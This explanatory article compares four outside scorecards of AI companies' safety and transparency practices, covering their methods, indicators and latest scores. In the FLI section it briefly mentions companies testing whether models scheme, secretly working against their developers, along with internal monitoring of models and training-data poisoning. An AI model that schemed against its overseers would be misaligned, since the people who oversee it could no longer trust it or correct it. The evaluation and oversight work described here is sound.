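# Independent scorecards of AI companies' safety practices: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the FLI AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

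## What the four scorecards are and why outsiders score AI companies

Since 2023, several groups outside the AI industry have published scorecards, which give AI companies comparable scores or grades for how they handle safety or how much they tell the public about their models. Four projects have done this in some depth: the Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford University, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the ratings by SaferAI, and AI Lab Watch, a website by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. None of the four has legal power over the companies, which can answer or ignore them.

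The four scorecards differ on whether Meta ranks above or below Google. SaferAI's latest ratings, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), put Meta just ahead, with 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%. The other three put Meta behind. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32 on a scale that runs up to 4.3. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%. Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores Google as a whole rather than its DeepMind lab, places Meta last among the six companies covered in every edition, including Google.

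One ranking shows a lead of one percentage point, which is effectively a tie, while another shows a four-to-one gap. The results differ mostly because the projects set out to score different things. SaferAI, for example, looked only at explicit written commitments.

### The four projects

Stanford's index is the oldest of the four. A team led by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models released it in October 2023 with colleagues from MIT and Princeton. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models, trained on broad data, that their developers or other firms can adapt to many uses. Most developers have several, so the team scores each company on a single flagship model. For the latest edition, the team chose each flagship based on the resources the company had spent on it, its capabilities and its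 impact on society as of May 2025. It chose Gemini 2.5 for Google and Llama 4 for Meta.

The index has 100 indicators. An indicator is the smallest item that a scorecard assesses. Here, each one covers whether a company discloses a particular piece of information, such as the amount of computation in the final training run or the policy on protecting whistleblowers. Related indicators form a domain. Wan and colleagues use three: "upstream" for the data, labor and computing power that go into a model, "model" for its properties, risks and release, and "downstream" for its distribution and use. The team scored 10 companies in October 2023, 14 in May 2024 and 13 in December 2025. It calls the index annual, although nineteen months separate the last two editions. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition.

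The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024, covering six companies, and has published three more editions since, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The index is the most actively maintained of the four projects. The institute gathers the evidence, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades. The 2026 panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. They graded nine companies, using 37 indicators across six domains. The domains range from "current harms" to "existential safety", which covers what a company is doing about the possible loss of control of far more capable systems.

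Some of the evidence comes from system cards, also called model cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that a developer usually publishes when it releases the model. The institute also sends the companies a questionnaire. New editions come out often, so the date of a score matters. Meta ranked sixth in December 2025, with a score of 1.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and had risen to fourth by July 2026.

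SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, an organization that tests AI models, lists components that recur across twelve of these policies. They include security measures against theft of a model, restrictions on how the company deploys it, and capability thresholds at which it would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

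SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. For the 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues rated only the frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Big companies also publish more than small ones, so counting everything could favor the big ones. The assessment applies 65 indicators in four domains (SaferAI calls these criteria and dimensions) to twelve companies. SaferAI plans to keep the method fixed so that it can track companies over time, but the scores have started to go out of date. Anthropic's is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

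AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman, who launched it in 2024. He later rebuilt it from scratch and announced the new version on 26 May 2025 in his newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*. The site lists indicators, which are things a company could do to reduce extreme risks from AI. It collects public information on what seven companies are doing about each one and gives each company a percentage score. Each indicator and each domain has a weight, which is its share of the total score. "Risk assessment", which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, makes up 27% of the score, while "planning" for the possibility that such capabilities appear soon and that safety proves difficult makes up 6%.

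On the site, Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the rebuilt version, he wrote that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. The latest known scores are dated 13 July 2025, which makes them the oldest of the four current sets. It is unclear whether he still updates them.

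### Why outsiders keep score

Outsiders score AI companies mainly because developers have largely decided for themselves what to tell the public. When the Stanford team launched its index, its usual example was OpenAI, which had said it would not be transparent about most aspects of GPT-4, then its flagship model. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says that without transparency, businesses cannot tell whether they can safely build on a model, academics cannot rely on it for research, and consumers do not learn its limits or where to turn if it harms them. Bommasani added that regulators cannot even ask the right questions.

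Two years later, disclosure still depended mostly on company choice. In December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Common pressure from the market or governments would be unlikely to leave so wide a gap. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concluded that transparency depends on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

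Companies also made promises that nobody was responsible for checking. Nine of the ten companies in the first Stanford index had given the Biden administration voluntary commitments on managing the risks of AI. More promises followed in autumn 2023, ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November. On 27 October, the government published 42 best practices for developers of the most advanced AI, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request.

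This gave outsiders company statements on the same topics and a common standard to judge them against, both of which they had lacked. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, scored the statements in a 2023 rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it failed, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the 84 possible points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

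Many of the problems with later scorecards already appear in this exercise. Anthropic lost marks on data controls partly because it had apparently read a question about training data in general as being about user data only. Amazon gave a short answer and lost points for things it did not mention. In both cases the score reflects how the company filled in a form as well as how it runs its business. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the wording was too loose to distinguish between them. Meta came last of the six here, but it ranked first of ten, with 54 points out of 100, in the Stanford index released nine days before the companies published their policies. Both results can be right, because Meta earned its Stanford rank in good part by being open about how it built its model, whereas the Cambridge reviewers marked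 its policy down on keeping models secure and preventing misuse.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. In the latest edition of its index, which covers evidence up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still urged Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish a full framework.

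The Seoul promise gave SaferAI comparable documents from a dozen companies. It did not make those documents binding, although laws in California and the European Union now refer to such frameworks. Companies can rewrite their own policies, and several have. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

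In the meantime, the scorers' aims are fairly modest. Stelling and colleagues expect companies to care about a public score when it affects their reputation with recruits or regulators. They also expect that once one company has published detailed danger thresholds or brought in outside auditors, its competitors will find it harder to argue that such steps are impractical. A side-by-side comparison makes this difference between companies visible, which a report on a single company cannot do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a company could improve its score by writing a stronger promise without changing anything else.

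### Disclosure, promise and practice

A score may describe what a company discloses, what it promises or what it does. At least two of the four scorecards are not verdicts on what companies do, though people tend to read them all that way.

The Stanford index is designed to measure disclosure. A company that reveals that it does not pay its workers a living wage, or that training its model took an enormous amount of energy, still earns the point. Stanford HAI presented disclosure as a first step, after which regulators and lawmakers could decide what has to change. A high score therefore means that outsiders can find out about a company's practices, even if those practices are bad.

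SaferAI scores companies on what they promise to do. Its reviewers give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because it is hard to hold a company to a promise with an escape clause. They do not judge whether the promised procedures are good, so a company could score well for clearly defining danger thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. They also do not check whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Scores can also be too low, because a careful company that writes little down will look worse than it is. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is more or less careful than its score suggests.

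Most readers want to know about companies' practice, which is the hardest of the three to see from outside. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch both try to assess it, but they also have to rely on what companies disclose and promise. Ten of the institute's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and another four concern safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch bases 8% of its total score on companies' sharing of information about risks. Still, a broader scorecard can check promises against other evidence and so find problems that policies alone don't reveal. For example, the Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticizing the firm.

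The table below lists the latest known edition of each scorecard. Scores from different scorecards can't be compared directly. SaferAI's highest score is Anthropic's 34%, but 34 points on the Stanford index would put a company in the middle of the field. The scorecards also cover different companies. IBM, which leads the Stanford index by a wide margin, appears on none of the other three.

| Scorecard | Object scored | Evidence | Scale | Companies | Latest edition |
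|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Transparency reports, prepared by the company or by the Stanford team from public information | 0 to 100 points | 13 | December 2025 |
| FLI AI Safety Index | Practice, along with disclosure and promises | Public information and companies' survey answers, up to 3 June 2026 | F to A+ (0 to 4.3) | 9 | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Promises | Published safety frameworks only | 0 to 100% | 12 | December 2025 |
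| AI Lab Watch | Practice on extreme risks, along with disclosure and plans | Public information | 0 to 100% | 7 | July 2025 |

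## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: one hundred questions about disclosure

Stanford's index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each listed piece of information that a company discloses about its flagship model and the business around it. As of early October 2026, the latest edition seems to be the one from December 2025. The thirteen companies in it averaged just under 41 points, compared with an average of 58 in the 2024 edition, which used different and often less strict indicators.

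### From invitation to score

The 2025 edition took the team a year. They first rewrote the indicators, which hadn't changed since 2023, and asked outside researchers and the index's advisory board to review the new list. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Wan and colleagues had concluded that companies were getting some points for useless statements. Under the old rules, a developer could get credit for describing its language model as capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how the model behaves.

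Other changes made the questions easier to answer. Companies had disclosed nothing on some broad topics, such as where all their data came from, so the team now asks only about the five largest sources.

In late April 2025, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to take part, half as many as in 2024. They were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team then added six that it considered too important to leave out. It chose Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe.

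The other ten companies have no score. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. xAI did not submit a report either, but it was scored anyway and is at the bottom of the ranking.

The team scores each company on a transparency report, a document that answers the 100 indicators one by one. The seven participating companies had four weeks to write theirs, with up to two more on request. For the other six, team members compiled the reports from company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking member reviewed the material from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high on average as those the team compiled, partly because companies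 could include facts they had never published before.

The team also looked for information on these six companies with an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and open documents by itself. The agent ran on Claude 4, which was also the model the team was scoring for Anthropic. It made up to ten searches per indicator on the company's own sites and could read PDF files, the usual format for system cards.

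Team members compared the agent's results with their own notes. On average, for each company, the agent found information they had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. It did best on downstream questions, where it added material on 14 indicators for Alibaba alone. On upstream questions, it missed more than it added. Wan and colleagues say this is because upstream information tends to be in a few long documents that need close reading, while downstream information is scattered over many pages.

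But the agent could not do the job alone. The human researchers mostly erred by overlooking information, while the agent also returned passages that only looked relevant, and it often took expert knowledge to tell the difference. The team reviewed all of the agent's findings by hand, and people decided all the published scores.

Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators required 1,300 decisions. Two team members made each one independently, disagreed on 138, and settled those by discussion. The team then sent every company, including those that had not submitted a report, its provisional scores and the reasons for them. The companies initially had a week to respond, and many later exchanged emails or held meetings with the team.

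In these exchanges, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators on average, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These gains are large relative to the final average score of 41, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it put into answering the team.

### What earns a point

The table shows how the team divides the 100 indicators. Each one is worth a single point, with no partial credit.

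| Domain | Indicators | Topics (number of indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Acquiring data (12), processing data (3), properties of the data (5), computing power (9), training methods (3), cost and organization (2) |
| Model | 30 | Basic information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), mitigations (5), release (8) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), model behavior policy (4), mitigations in products (5), acceptable use policy (5), accountability (3) |

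The upstream indicators even cover what the developer paid the people who produced some of the data and how much energy the training used. The model indicators include the tests the developer ran and the steps it took to release the model to the public. The downstream indicators include how many people use the model, what the developer forbids them to do with it and how outsiders can report a flaw.

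Safety is a fairly small part of the index. Ten indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures to reduce them, fewer than the 12 on acquiring data. Other indicators also bear on safety, including those on risk thresholds, security incidents and whistleblowers.

Each indicator comes with a short definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists these rules next to the company's answers. To earn the point for training data size, a developer must give the amount to one significant figure in a suitable unit, such as words or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), with separate figures for text, images and other kinds of data. It must count only training data, not data that it kept for testing or collected but did not use. The example answer is 3 trillion tokens of text, a million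 images and 500,000 hours of audio.

A single total for everything a company had collected would fail on two counts. Anthropic gave no figure and wrote that the information was proprietary. The team gave it no point, because explaining a refusal to disclose does not count as disclosure. Five companies earned the point: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer.

Points for disclosing training compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, are harder to get. The team asks companies for the amount used in the final training run and, as a separate indicator, the amount including experiments. Only IBM and Writer disclosed either. Google refused, saying that such numbers, combined with details of the model's design, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models.

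One indicator is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, which Wan and colleagues define as the levels at which a developer considers a risk unacceptably high, moderately high or low enough for normal use. A company might withhold a model that crosses the highest threshold and run extra safety checks on one that crosses a lower threshold. A general promise to release only safe models would not meet this definition, because it does not specify any levels. Seven companies disclosed their thresholds. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were among those that did not.

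The scorers can be strict about completeness. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication (removing repeated material) and classification. Anthropic got no point for disclosing its data processing methods, because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

A company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it doesn't know the answer. For example, a developer that trains its model on rented computers may have no record of the energy they used. The team gives it the point if it says so and names the company that has the figure. The team usually also gives the point when a contract forbids disclosure, if the developer is clear about the obligation. Anthropic did not benefit from this rule when it withheld what it pays for licensed data, because it cited competitive advantage and intellectual property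 rather than its contracts.

### The results for 2025

The scores fall into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78. The next seven companies, from Anthropic down to Alibaba, average 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15.

| Company | Flagship model | Score | Model weights | Customers | Report prepared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Open | Businesses | Company |
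| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Closed | Both | Stanford team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Closed | Both | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Closed | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Open | Both | Stanford team |
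| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Open | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Open | Both | Stanford team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Closed | Both | Stanford team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Closed | Consumers | Stanford team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Closed | Both | Stanford team |

The average slightly flatters the field, because the three leaders pull it above the median score of 35, which belongs to OpenAI. IBM, which earned the record score, may have had less to lose than Google or OpenAI by explaining how it built its models. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, which is modest by the standards of the largest developers. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computation for the models that probably used the most, judging by estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

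Companies are most secretive about what goes into a model. On average they earned 9 of the 34 points for these "upstream" disclosures, compared with 14 of 30 for the model itself and 18 of 36 downstream. Mistral and Midjourney earned no upstream points, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and IBM earned all 34. Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, with 15% of the available points. They earned 26% on computing power. Ten of the thirteen companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Among the big American technology companies, only Meta disclosed any, estimating 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for its flagship model.

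The companies disclosed almost as little about what happens after release, earning 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. They scored highest on mitigations in products (75%), and on acceptable use policies and release (69% each). Wan and colleagues point out that much of this is information that customers need or the law already requires. For instance, all thirteen companies publish their terms of use, which also help protect them in court.

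Companies also preferred to publish test results that helped them. Twelve companies, all except Midjourney, published results on their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three companies showed how well their mitigations worked. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, although a model can score higher on questions it has already seen without being more capable. Wan and colleagues suggest that a high capability score attracts customers, whereas disclosing a risk could help someone sue the company.

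The five developers with open weights average 50 points, and the eight with closed weights average 35. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when they are open, anyone can download and run the model. Most of the open developers' lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, and the median open developer scores 32, below the closed developers' median of 37. A company can evidently release its weights and still disclose very little about how it made the model. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, came second.

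The difference between business and consumer companies is bigger. Wan and colleagues sorted the companies by whether they offer a mobile app, direct access to their flagship model for software developers, or both. The four that sell mainly to businesses average 68, the seven that do both average 30, and the two consumer companies average 22.5. One explanation is that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and the safety tests. An ordinary ChatGPT user has less need for these details.

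This explanation is plausible, though the groups are small and Amazon, also a business supplier, scored only 39. Part of the gap may come from the rule on missing information. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model, yet Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four. Both told the team that they lack important information about usage because their customers hold it. A company with a popular chatbot can't give that answer, because it runs the service itself.

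Geography seems to matter less. American companies average 43 points and the other four average 36, but without IBM the American average also falls to about 36.

The best-known American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored close together, between 31 and 46. All five belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what they disclose. They suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, missing those for the terms of its program for rewarding people who report flaws and for its policy on deleting users' data.

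### Being transparent and being safe

The index scores disclosure, so a company can earn as many points for publishing poor results as for publishing good ones. IBM's report includes its model's results on a test for harmful output, with scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in categories such as violence and deception, where higher is better. IBM got its point for publishing risk results and would have got the same point if the scores had been half as high.

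To earn the point for the indicator on data workers, the people who write or label training data, a developer has to disclose their pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them work, and how it protects them. Anthropic described its protections in some detail but didn't disclose the pay, so it didn't get the point. Yet a developer can also earn the point by saying it is unaware of these practices, so a company that never asked how its contractors treat people can score higher on this indicator than one that set standards for them but didn't disclose their pay.

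Disclosure and conduct are not completely separate. Some points require a company to have acted, because it can't publish the results of safety tests it never ran. One point goes to companies that release their models' weights, which is as much a product decision as a disclosure, and whether it is good for safety is disputed. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, but they also let anyone remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

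The total score can mislead a reader who cares mainly about safety. Writer's total is about twice OpenAI's, but on the ten indicators about risks and mitigations, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. IBM led on these indicators, as it did overall, with nine points. Anthropic earned seven, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. These points still measure disclosure, so xAI may have done some of the work without disclosing it, but they are closer than the total to what most people mean when they ask which company is more careful.

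### Why measure disclosure at all?

In its answers to the index team, Anthropic objected that disclosing its sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", according to Stanford CRFM. That is true, and the index doesn't contradict it. Wan and colleagues treat transparency as a means to ends such as better corporate governance, less harm to society and more competition. They also think researchers have put too much effort into testing models and too little into tracking the companies, whose decisions and incentives determine what kind of models get built.

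A stronger objection is that disclosure has drawbacks. Google told the team that detailed information about training data could help people poison it by planting material that makes a model misbehave, and it also cited trade secrets. Some of this is hard for an outsider to assess. Wan and colleagues list the drawbacks of transparency, and the cases where it conflicts with other values, as questions for further research.

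The security argument has limits, though. One indicator covers how a company protects its model from theft, a subject on which secrecy would seem most reasonable. Eight of the thirteen companies earned the point, including Google and Anthropic, which had both cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Companies seem able to describe their protections in general terms without revealing much that would help a thief.

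That indicator also offers some evidence that asking companies for information can get them to publish it. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result in 2025 partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ, and the index has little influence on a company that does not care about its rank.

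For this reason, the index is also meant to show lawmakers where pressure from customers and competitors is not working. Training data is the main example. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to bring more openness here, since it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. But in March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary that followed the official template. They reviewed five summaries from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, and judged four of them good enough, so it is possible to produce an adequate summary.

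Penalties under the Act were not due to start until August 2026, which may explain some of the delay. The Stanford team wrote its 2025 data indicators to match the EU template, so the index's next edition should show whether the prospect of fines has made the large developers disclose more.

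## The FLI AI Safety Index: letter grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute leaves the grades to its panel's judgement, whereas the Stanford team uses a formula to turn evidence into a score. The institute can therefore cover things that don't fit a yes-or-no question, such as how a company treats employees who raise concerns, but its grades are harder for outsiders to check.

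The July 2026 edition seems to be the latest as of early October, and is the one listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page.

### Collecting the evidence

The institute mainly grades companies that have released the most capable models and are still investing in new ones. For this edition, it chose them using the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, and evidence of continued investment. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European company of the nine. DeepSeek had no model in the leading group at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in very advanced systems.

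Staff gathered evidence on the 37 indicators until 3 June. They used system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, testimony to governments, benchmark results and news reports. They preferred companies' own documents to press coverage but relied on journalists for practices the companies had not disclosed.

On 20 April, the institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Almost half the questions are about whistleblowing. The others cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. The replies can contain unflattering facts. Z.ai, for example, said it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release.

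All of this goes into 85 pages of grading sheets. For each indicator, staff write down a definition, the reason for including it, related legal requirements and what they found about each company. They also summarize Chinese regulation for the reviewers, because Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments, which may partly reflect how their government regulates AI. For example, a national standard requires DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to label AI-generated text, while staff found no text watermarks at Anthropic or Meta. The reviewers decide for themselves how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law.

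### What the reviewers grade

| Domain | Indicators | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, efforts to draw out hidden abilities, trials with human participants, independent review, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards, watermarks, user privacy, safety incidents, military use |
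| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable systems, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, openness and quality of the whistleblowing policy, treatment of whistleblowers |
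| Information sharing | 10 | Instructions given to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, statements about extreme risks, lobbying |

The indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, and one of those for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

These are very different kinds of evidence. Someone else could reproduce a benchmark result. A company's legal structure is a matter of record, but reviewers can only guess whether it would still constrain the company when safety and profit conflict. To assess lobbying, reviewers have to interpret statements and donations. The institute warns reviewers that its entries on military use range from official contracts to press reports that the companies dispute. Plans for existential safety are the hardest to judge because they concern systems that nobody has built yet.

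The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so the reviewers decide how to weigh, for example, a wrongful-death lawsuit against benchmark scores.

### From a grading sheet to a grade

One of the six indicators for risk assessment is whether a company runs human uplift trials. In such a trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools, such as internet access, and compare how well the two groups do at a task that could lead to serious harm. The difference is the "uplift" from the model. Google DeepMind says it uses trials in real laboratories because written tests capture hands-on knowledge poorly.

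The institute tells reviewers to check whether an uplift study compares results with and without AI, uses participants with relevant expertise and realistic tasks, and publishes its methods and findings. It says researchers should also test the model without its safety filters, to find out how much harm it could enable in the worst case. The institute adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions uplift studies as one way to evaluate a model.

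Anthropic had run no uplift trial for its flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, but it had run two for the previous version, Opus 4.6, including a virology trial with PhD-level experts. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized trial since the system card for GPT-5, several models earlier. Google DeepMind reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Panoplia Laboratories had run a randomized trial with novices that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for each of the other six companies is "Not Mentioned".

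The sheet has no score for the indicator, so each reviewer has to decide whether a trial on an earlier model counts, then weigh that with the other five indicators to give a single grade for risk assessment. A trial on Opus 4.6 probably provides some evidence about Opus 4.7, so lenient and strict reviewers could reasonably grade Anthropic differently on the same facts. In its own summary, the institute takes the strict view that no company ran uplift trials on the flagship models.

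Reviewers also get a short description of what each letter means. In risk assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with strong independent review and no potential for serious harm. A C means partial testing with little outside input, where the company mostly controls serious harms. An F means there is no credible assessment. These descriptions combine the quality of the testing with the danger of the model, but a company might test its model very well and find that it is dangerous.

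Probably no company could have earned an A, because FLI staff found no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer meets its obligations under the law, including those on its safety framework. This audit is narrower than a scientific review of the developer's tests.

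Five of the seven reviewers are professors who work on AI: Russell, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The other two are Trager and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Each grades only the domains close to their field and can add comments on a company or a whole domain.

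The experts had less than five weeks to grade the companies, since they received the sheets on 3 June and Axios reported the results on 7 July. The institute averages their grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential.

### The July 2026 results

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
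|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
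| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of the others, but even Anthropic got only a C+ overall. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI came first in risk assessment and Anthropic in the other five domains. OpenAI's lead must be small, since all three companies got a C+ in risk assessment. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme (secretly work against their developers).

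OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of the model finished only after its staff had been using it widely. This left the period of internal use largely unassessed, even though a highly capable model could do harm inside a company too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay some of their testers, which the reviewers saw as limiting the testers' independence. Both companies say payment never depends on the findings.

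Grades were highest for information sharing. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI publishes some of its prompts, and the other six publish neither. The reviewers marked OpenAI and Google DeepMind down partly for their lobbying. They saw a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says in public about risk and how Google behaves in politics.

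In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. These policies offer several ways to report a concern, including anonymously, but include almost nothing on how the company should investigate a report. The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated people who raised concerns as their policies promised.

Existential safety was the weakest domain, with six of the nine companies failing. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leaders, which got their better grades for publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but "entirely inadequate". Another criticized companies for relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The reviewer is right that finding a dangerous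 goal in a model doesn't remove it, though supporters of interpretability could reply that developers can hardly prevent a problem they can't detect.

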